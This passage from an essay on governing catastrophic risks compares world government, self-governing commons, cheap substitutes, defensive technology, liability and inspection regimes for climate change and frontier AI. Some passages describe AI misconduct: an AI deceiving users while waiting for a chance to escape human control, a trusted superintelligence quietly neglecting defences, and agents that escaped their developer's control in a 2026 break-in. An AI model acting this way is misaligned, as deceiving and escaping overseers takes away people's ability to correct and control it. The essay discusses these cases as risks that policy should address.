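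The calculation assumes that nothing else changes the odds. In *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, James Hughes (2008) replies to libertarians that anarchy carries risks, just as government does. A world war fought with new weapons could also end with one power ruling everyone. But Caplan's estimate for a single world government is high enough that anyone who proposes one should explain how its subjects could remove bad rulers.

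### What governments did with earlier powers

Caplan fears that exaggerated warnings of doom could become the excuse for a world government. Population growth, Hardin's own subject, provides an example. Many experts in the 1960s and 1970s expected it to cause mass famine. In *Just One Child* (2008), the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh describes how Chinese missile scientists used mathematical models, inspired by Western work on the limits to growth, to argue for limiting most couples to one child.

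China introduced the one-child policy around 1980 and kept it for 35 years, enforcing it with fines, sterilisations and forced abortions. But the average number of births per woman had already fallen from nearly six in 1970 to under three in 1979. Birth rates also fell steeply in countries that used little or no coercion, such as Thailand.

India also used coercion to limit births, but it stopped sooner. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared an emergency in 1975, suspended civil liberties and jailed opponents. In one year, officials sterilised more than six million people, many of them under pressure. The sterilisation campaign collapsed after she called an election in 1977 and lost. Unlike Chinese citizens, Indian voters could remove the people responsible for the mistake.

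Governments often keep or misuse powers granted in a crisis. The German decree that suspended civil liberties after the Reichstag fire in February 1933 stayed in force until the Nazi regime fell. After the attacks of September 2001, the American government secretly collected records of most Americans' phone calls. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, found no case involving a threat to the United States in which this programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Singapore promised to use data from its COVID-19 tracing app only for tracing infections, then revealed in January 2021 that the police could use it in criminal investigations.

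Emergency powers do not always last. Most democracies lifted their pandemic restrictions within about two years. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015, after Edward Snowden revealed it, and Singapore limited police use of data from its contact-tracing app to serious crimes. These corrections depended on elections, legislatures or a free press. A world authority would need equivalents, and nobody has tested them on that scale.

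### One authority or many experiments?

Bostrom recognises that a world government would be a single point of failure. If it adopted a bad policy, no independent country would be left to try a better one. Suppose any government has a 10% chance of choosing the wrong policy. Under a world government, that is also the chance that nobody gets it right. With five independent governments, the chance that all of them are wrong is 0.001%, and those that fail can copy one that succeeds.

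When one mistake would destroy everyone, the comparison reverses, because the chance that at least one of the five is wrong is 41%. Independent governments are an advantage in choosing a population or economic policy, where each country mostly suffers from its own mistakes, but a disadvantage in deciding whether to release a virus that could kill billions. This supports Bess's proposal to give a common authority power over a few dangers and leave everything else to separate countries. Keeping the list of dangers short would be difficult, because officials can describe many ordinary activities as sources of danger.

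### When does a risk wrong other people?

People who create a danger impose risk on others, a fact often left out when restraint is described as a sacrifice of freedom for safety. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others, but he did not require it to wait until the harm occurred. In his view, someone who causes a "definite risk of damage" to others can no longer claim that the matter is their own business.

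But Mill warned that governments are more likely to abuse a power to prevent crimes than a power to punish them, because almost any freedom could make some crime easier. For poisons, which have innocent uses, he suggested that sellers record the buyer's name and address, the amount and the stated purpose. People could still buy poison, but it would be harder to use it unnoticed. A register of large chip clusters works on a similar principle.

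Robert Nozick defended strong individual rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), but he found risk a difficult problem. Almost everything people do carries some risk for others, so banning all risky activities would make normal life impossible. Allowing them all, as long as people pay for any harm they cause, would leave everyone afraid of harms that no payment could make good. Nozick concluded that society may ban some risky activities but must compensate people whom the ban seriously disadvantages. For example, if it forbids someone with epilepsy to drive, it should help pay for other transport.

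On this view, a miner who loses a job to climate policy, or a poor country that has to give up cheap coal, has a claim to compensation. A company has a weaker claim if it must give up a project that its own managers believe might kill everyone, because it could not compensate the victims and most of the people at risk never agreed to the project.

A small risk to each person becomes serious across a large population. Caplan calculates that if each of seven billion people faces a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of death, and a life is worth $10 million, the total expected cost is $70 billion. He adds that no sensible person would lose sleep over such a risk to their own life. Both judgements are reasonable, so individuals may rightly ignore a danger that governments should spend billions to prevent. A 1% chance of human extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

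Mill's principle is harder to apply to emissions. One car journey creates no definite risk for anyone, and the harm comes from billions of journeys together. A government can justify a rule for all drivers by the total harm from driving, but it can't plausibly treat each driver as an attacker.

Restraint can also leave people worse off without their consent. If a pause in AI development delayed a cure, some patients who might have lived would die. Mill's harm principle gives more weight to imposing a danger than to withholding a benefit, but patients who need the cure may not accept that distinction.

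### Is an unused power harmless?

Under the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition of freedom, a surveillance system can take away freedom even while it is switched off. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has the power to interfere in a person's choices at will. A slave with a kind master may do much as he likes, but he is still unfree because the master could change his mind. The slave knows this and has to keep the master happy.

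Pettit argues that a law can restrict people without dominating them if it serves their common interests and they can effectively challenge it. A carbon tax that voters can repeal may therefore leave people free in this sense, even if it interferes with them every day. Bostrom's standby system would dominate everyone if its controllers were unaccountable, even though it would hardly interfere with anyone.

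The same idea applies to states. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China could together change rules that bind every other member. Even if they acted wisely, smaller countries would have to rely on their goodwill.

But people can also be dominated when they have no protector. If a few executives can decide to take a serious risk with everyone's lives, and nobody outside the company can stop them, the public depends on their goodwill. Pettit's idea therefore doesn't support leaving developers unregulated. It supports public authority over private power only if people can hold that authority to account.

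### What three kinds of restraint would take away

A carbon tax, a cap on large AI training runs and monitoring everyone are all coercive, but they affect different people and require very different information.

| | Carbon tax | Cap on large training runs | Monitoring every person |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whom it restricts directly** | Users of fossil fuels | Owners of large chip clusters | Everyone |
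| **What they lose** | Money | The right to train above the cap | Privacy |
| **What the authority must know** | How much fuel companies sell | Where the chips are and what they are doing | What each person is doing at every moment |
| **If it misses one violation** | Almost no harm | Little harm near the cap, perhaps great harm far above it | Perhaps a destroyed city |
| **How people could end it** | Repeal | Repeal, though rebuilding may take years | Only by organising under surveillance |

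Under a carbon tax of $50 per tonne of carbon dioxide, a driver who burns 1,000 litres of petrol a year would pay about $115 for the resulting 2.3 tonnes. Drivers can pay the tax, drive less or buy an electric car. The government can collect it from fuel companies without knowing where anyone goes. The tax can be a heavy burden for poor households, but a government can return the revenue to them. It mainly infringes on property, and democracies already tax fuel.

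The cap on training is stricter, because a developer cannot pay to exceed it. It directly restricts few people, although many could lose the benefits of better AI. Inspecting chips threatens trade secrets more than private life. The research ban that accompanies the cap threatens freedom more, because it limits what scientists may investigate and publish.

Monitoring everyone would affect every other freedom. People who know somebody may be watching are less likely to join an unpopular party, consult a lawyer or meet a journalist. They would need these freedoms to correct the monitoring system if it went wrong. Home-made weapons that could kill millions might justify monitoring everyone, but neither climate change nor today's frontier AI requires anything close to it.

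Controlling AI without such monitoring could become harder. As training methods become more efficient, training a dangerous model may eventually require so few chips that the draft treaty would leave them unmonitored. Inspectors would then have to look for smaller and smaller groups of chips, and perhaps later for software on ordinary computers. A cap on training therefore restricts freedom least while dangerous AI still needs large data centres, although the evidence of danger may be weakest then.

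## Can dangers be limited without concentrating power?

People already limit many dangers without concentrating much power. They police their neighbours, make safer products cheaper, charge companies for the risks they take, or inspect a few large producers. Bostrom thinks that stopping home-made weapons of mass destruction might take near-total surveillance, and Caplan fears that a world government able to provide it could become a lasting tyranny, but few dangers require choosing between these two risks.

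### Users who police one another

Hardin's herders ruin their pasture because nobody stops them. Ostrom studied herders, fishers and farmers who had stopped one another from overusing shared resources, sometimes for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Her *Governing the Commons* (1990) draws eight design principles from arrangements that had lasted, and frontier AI developers meet few of them.

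| Ostrom's principle | Do frontier AI developers meet it? |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on the resource and on who may use it | Partly, since few companies can train the largest models |
| Benefits in proportion to costs, under rules that suit local conditions | No, because companies keep the profits and everyone shares the danger |
| Most people affected by the rules can help to change them | No |
| Monitors who answer to the users | Partly, through outside evaluators |
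| Penalties that start small and grow with repeated offences | Only for minor breaches |
| Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | Hardly |
| Governments that let users make their own rules | Mostly |
| Small groups organised within larger ones | Hardly |

In Nepal, farmers run some irrigation systems and state agencies run others, so Ostrom could compare users with governments as managers. The farmers' systems, often built from stones, mud and branches, generally produced more food and got more water to the fields at the far end than the agencies' concrete ones. Upstream farmers had to leave enough water for downstream farmers, whose help they needed to repair a crude dam every year. Where a permanent dam needed little repair, upstream farmers could take what they liked. In *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), her Nobel lecture, Ostrom concludes that governments do not always protect important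 resources better than users do. She also reports that letting people talk reduced overharvesting in laboratory games, although game theory predicts it would make no difference.

Ostrom applied this work to the climate in *A polycentric approach for coping with climate change* (2009). She argued that global policies alone would not create enough trust among citizens and firms, and that cities, regions and countries should experiment at the same time, compare results and monitor one another. Many local measures also benefit the places that adopt them. A city that replaces its diesel buses gets cleaner air even if no other city does the same, and other cities can follow if the new buses work well.

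Local efforts have not cut global emissions so far, and cleaner air alone doesn't give a city enough reason to make all the cuts the climate needs. Dietz, Ostrom and Stern acknowledge in *The Struggle to Govern the Commons* that local institutions often fail when conditions change rapidly. *Design Principles for Global Commons* finds that Ostrom's principles apply fairly well to global resources and the risks of new technologies, but need some changes.

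Self-government works well when many people cause damage slowly and can see what the others are doing, but badly when a single defector can cause the danger. If a farmer takes water out of turn, his neighbours lose only part of a harvest, so they can start with a small fine and raise it if he does it again. Nobody can deal with the release of an engineered virus this way.

Specialists have sometimes restrained themselves before any accident happened. In 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following February, scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on precautions that would let most of the work resume. But these scientists were few and knew one another, and many depended on the US National Institutes of Health, which in 1976 made similar precautions a condition of its funding.

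### When the safer choice is cheaper

Nobody has to police people who prefer the safer product. Substitutes made it easier to give up CFCs, and the price of clean energy is now making it easier to avoid fossil fuels in new power stations. The table gives global averages from *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report by the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA).

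| | Cost in 2025 | Change since 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Onshore wind | $33 per megawatt-hour | −71% |
| Solar | $44 per megawatt-hour | −89% |
| Offshore wind | $78 per megawatt-hour | −63% |
| Four-hour batteries, installed | $140 per kilowatt-hour of storage | about −95% |

More than 90% of the large renewable projects that opened in 2025 produced electricity more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil fuel plant could have. Solar panels stop producing power at sunset, but batteries can now make up for much of this. In very sunny regions, solar power with enough storage to run around the clock costs $54–82 per megawatt-hour, compared with $70–85 for new coal power in China and over $100 for new gas power worldwide, according to pv magazine's *Firm solar and storage costs fall to $54/MWh, says IRENA* (2026).

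Solar panels became much cheaper without a treaty requiring it. In 2000, Germany began guaranteeing producers of solar electricity high prices for 20 years, which created a market for panels while they were still expensive. Chinese manufacturers later built enormous factories. As a rule of thumb, the price of panels falls by about a fifth each time cumulative world production doubles, so ten doublings reduce it to roughly a tenth. A few countries paid for the early doublings, and every country can now buy the cheap panels.

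Cheaper equipment can make cutting emissions worthwhile even for a government that cares only about its own country. In Nordhaus's example, a country spends $100 on cutting emissions and gets back $20. If the new equipment also saves $90 of fuel, the net cost is $10, and the country gains $10 by acting alone. Dardour and colleagues estimate that renewables saved the world $480 billion in fossil fuel costs in 2025. Renewables also gave fuel importers some protection when the Strait of Hormuz closed in early 2026 and prices rose.

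Renewables made up 85.6% of the generating capacity added in 2025, according to GDN Online's *Near 700 GW surge in 2025 proves renewable energy resilience*, and 92.5% in 2024, according to IRENA's *Record-Breaking Annual Growth in Renewable Power Capacity* (2025). These shares overstate how much of the new electricity is clean, because the average solar plant produces only 16% of what it would at full power all year. In 2024, renewable generation grew by 9.8%, but generation from other sources also grew, by 1.4%, according to IRENA's *Renewable power generation records its fastest growth ever* (2026).

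A cheap alternative can meet most of the growth in demand without closing existing plants. Cheap solar power also helps least where borrowing is expensive, because a solar farm's owner pays nearly the whole cost at the start. The cost of solar equipment fell by about 6% in 2025, but solar electricity became no cheaper because higher financing costs offset the savings. Dardour and colleagues expect solar equipment to become about 40% cheaper by 2035, a much slower decline than in the past. Carbon prices and border levies can put more pressure on owners of old plants than cheaper panels do.

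Cheap substitutes work well against a slow danger with many contributors, since every coal plant that isn't built reduces the harm. They are less reliable when a single user of the dangerous technology could cause a disaster. For AI, the closest substitute might be a specialised system. A model that helps to design drugs but can't write software or make long-term plans could give patients much of what they hope for from general AI. But a company that wants to replace most of its office staff, or an army that wants an advantage in every field, has little reason to settle for specialised systems.

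### Building the defences first

In 2002, Bostrom proposed another way to steer invention, now usually called differential technology development. It means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect people from them. Someone who can't stop a dangerous technology from arriving may still be able to make sure the protection arrives first.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls his approach d/acc. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential, and "acc" for acceleration. In *d/acc* (2025), he wants to rely more on protecting people and less on pursuing attackers. He recommends technologies that favour defenders without giving a central authority more power, such as clean indoor air, vaccines that any modern clinic could make, and software that can be mathematically proven free of certain flaws.

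Buterin's strongest case is pandemics. *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) suggests that better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate detection of infections by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5, or 18 in total. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so even measles would stop spreading or nearly stop. The same measures would work whether an outbreak came from an accident, a terrorist or a hostile AI, so nobody would have to identify the culprit in advance. Buterin calls his arguments speculative, and the three factors are rough guesses.

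Buterin has also changed his mind about slowing AI down. He opposed it in an interview, *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024). By January 2025, he had accepted that if superintelligence might be only about five years away, building defences could take too long, and people might also have to slow the dangerous technology. That July, he wrote that superintelligence would be less risky in ten years than in three, and less risky still in thirty. But when Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to building large data centres, Buterin preferred to prepare an emergency "pause button" for later, according to Asianet Newsable's *Vitalik Buterin pushes back on Bernie Sanders call to pause AI data*.

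Buterin was answering *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone by 2030. Kokotajlo (2025), who co-wrote the scenario, agrees in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that protecting people is better than hunting down attackers where possible, but points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they can't make everyone wear body armour. He also thinks that a superintelligent AI trusted by its company and government could quietly neglect the defences that would stop it. In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent AI pessimist, asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions that other AI systems had encouraged. He argued that such an AI would already exist if defence naturally came first.

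Tom Davidson, another participant, was more hopeful. He argued that building factories and weapons takes years even for a very capable AI, so defenders whose own AI was six months behind might still have time. This would work only if at least one of the trailing systems were on the defenders' side. Defence is therefore most promising against many weak attackers, such as hackers or people with home-made viruses, and least promising against one AI far ahead of all others.

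Developers can also cite defence as a reason to race. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that defenders will need powerful AI, but that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Air filters avoid this problem because nobody can use them to attack.

### Making the builder pay

The company that takes a risk usually knows more about it than any regulator, so making it pay for the damage could encourage caution without regulators telling it what to do. But ordinary liability would not stop the builder in the earlier ten-country example, because its assets of 100 could not cover a loss of 1,000. Compulsory insurance might stop it. If the law required cover for the whole loss, an insurer that put the chance of disaster at 5% would charge at least 50, and the company would abandon a project worth only 10.

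Compulsory insurance works only if some insurer is able to pay. When American companies began planning nuclear power stations in the 1950s, no insurer could offer enough cover for the worst accidents. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 dealt with this by limiting how much the industry would have to pay. Today each site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors share the bill, up to about $160 million per reactor, bringing the total to about $16 billion. Beyond that, Congress would have to decide how to compensate the victims.

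The limit is also a subsidy, because operators don't pay to insure against the worst accidents. Japan's government has estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion. An American accident on that scale would cost several times what the fund holds.

Sharing the bill for accidents gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and their insurer took its ratings into account when setting premiums. The operators also feared that another accident would turn the public against the whole industry. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about them *Hostages of Each Other*. This was self-government of the kind Ostrom described, although a federal regulator with the power to close plants backed it.

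The legal scholar Gabriel Weil wants to use liability more to limit the dangers of AI. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he explains that American law generally requires victims to prove that a developer was negligent and rarely allows punitive damages, which go beyond compensation. He would make developers liable even if they had been careful. By 2026, his proposal also included compulsory insurance that increased with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the announcement of a talk at Harvard College (2026).

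Weil's most original idea concerns catastrophes that nobody could pay for or that would leave no court to hear the case. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he proposes charging developers for these in advance, through punitive damages for near misses. Suppose an AI system deceives its users, does limited harm and gets caught. A more cunning system might have waited for a chance to escape human control, as Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains. The court would therefore charge for both the harm done and the much greater harm the developer risked.

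In the example, the company can pay only 100 of the 1,000, so an expected loss of 45 goes unpaid. Suppose the same flaw is nine times as likely to cause a near miss as a catastrophe, so a near miss has a probability of 45%. Punitive damages of 100 for a near miss would then add 45 to the company's expected costs, matching the unpaid expected loss. But if near misses were only as likely as catastrophes, the damages would have to be 900, which the company couldn't pay.

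Weil's method therefore depends on frequent warnings. Writing for the Institute for Law & AI, he accepts that liability deals poorly with dangers that come without warning, and that it can't make a company pay for the harm that follows when its progress frightens rivals into rushing. Developers might also learn to prevent small, embarrassing failures without reducing the larger danger. He would therefore charge them more for failures whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. A court would need good evidence to identify those failures, and AI researchers often disagree about such evidence. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 looks like a candidate for the higher charge, because the damage was limited and the agents had escaped their developer's control.

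Other lawyers want liability to play a smaller part. Weil (2024) wrote *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* in reply to three critics who saw liability mainly as a "gap-filler" until governments regulate. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that holding companies liable regardless of fault could raise the cost of insuring against injury so much that the rule would hurt the people it should protect.

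Buterin suggests that the owners of any equipment an AI takes over to cause a catastrophe should be liable too. That would encourage owners to secure their computers, but it could also ruin those whose computers were hacked. He notes that liability has little effect on armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

Liability works best when a court can trace the harm to a few companies that can afford to pay damages. It works badly for climate change, since nobody can say whose emissions caused a particular flood. A carbon tax can charge emitters for the risk without tracing the harm to anyone in particular. For a sudden catastrophe, compulsory insurance is more useful than a lawsuit, because the company has to pay premiums before anything happens.

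### Inspectors who answer to others

Some dangers require a rule that nobody can pay to avoid. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans its 193 members from ever making chemical weapons, and enforces the ban with inspectors who have limited powers. Many ingredients also have peaceful uses, so companies must declare them only if they handle more than a set amount. For example, armies used phosgene in the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics. Companies must declare it above 30 tonnes a year, and routine inspections start at 200 tonnes.

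The Convention restricts the inspectors as well as the companies. They must give five days' notice before inspecting a phosgene plant, finish within 24 hours, and inspect it at most twice a year. A government can reject individual inspectors in advance. Managers may cover documents and equipment unrelated to the inspection. In the United States, if the owner refuses to let inspectors in, the government must ask a judge for a warrant. The inspectors' organisation reports to a council of 41 countries and publishes an account of its work every year.

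By July 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. But inspectors found that Syria had used chemical weapons after joining in 2013, and Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018. Any member can demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory at short notice, and the treaty's executive council can stop it only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. No member has ever done so, perhaps because governments fear retaliation or the embarrassment of finding nothing.

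Another common safeguard is an expiry date, which forces supporters of a power to defend it again. Congress allowed the provision behind the American phone-records programme to lapse in March 2020. But lawmakers can renew a law out of habit. The Price-Anderson Act originally covered reactors licensed in its first ten years, and after several extensions it now runs until 2065.

A US bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would halt construction of new AI data centres until national safeguards were in place (Daly, 2026, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*). It would affect few companies directly and sets a condition for ending the pause. But the condition includes protecting workers, consumers and the environment, so opponents of AI could argue almost indefinitely that it had not been met.

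Buterin's proposed pause button would use the chips themselves to limit the enforcer's power. Large AI chips would run only if three international bodies each approved them every week, and at least one of the three would have no ties to the military. Chips in home computers would be exempt. In an emergency, this could cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Each approval would have to cover all the large chips at once, so none of the bodies could switch off a rival's machines and leave its own running.

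Requiring all three approvals makes the system cautious but also easy to stop by mistake. Suppose each body independently has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing approval and a 20% chance of overlooking a real danger.

| Approvals needed to keep running | Chance of stopping by mistake | Chance of running despite real danger |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 14% | 0.8% |
| Any two | 0.7% | 10% |

Requiring approval from all three bodies also lets any one of them threaten to shut down the world's AI industry unless its demands are met. Requiring only two approvals would prevent this, but more real dangers would be missed. The better choice depends on whether a needless shutdown would only lose money or would also disrupt hospitals and power grids that have come to rely on the chips.

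Narrow rules of this kind suit dangers that require large, slow and visible preparations, whether the harm is gradual or sudden. An inspector can wait two days for a warrant if training a forbidden model takes four months, but not if someone can grow a virus in a week. Buterin regards his pause button as a stopgap because he expects a laptop will eventually do what takes a supercomputer today. The pause would give people time to develop defences that don't depend on inspectors.

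Armed forces will also press for exemptions, and he warns that a treaty granting them could make matters worse by leaving AI development to the military. The Chemical Weapons Convention is an encouraging precedent, because nearly all the weapons its members destroyed under inspection had belonged to armies. But most of those armies had already stopped expecting to use them.
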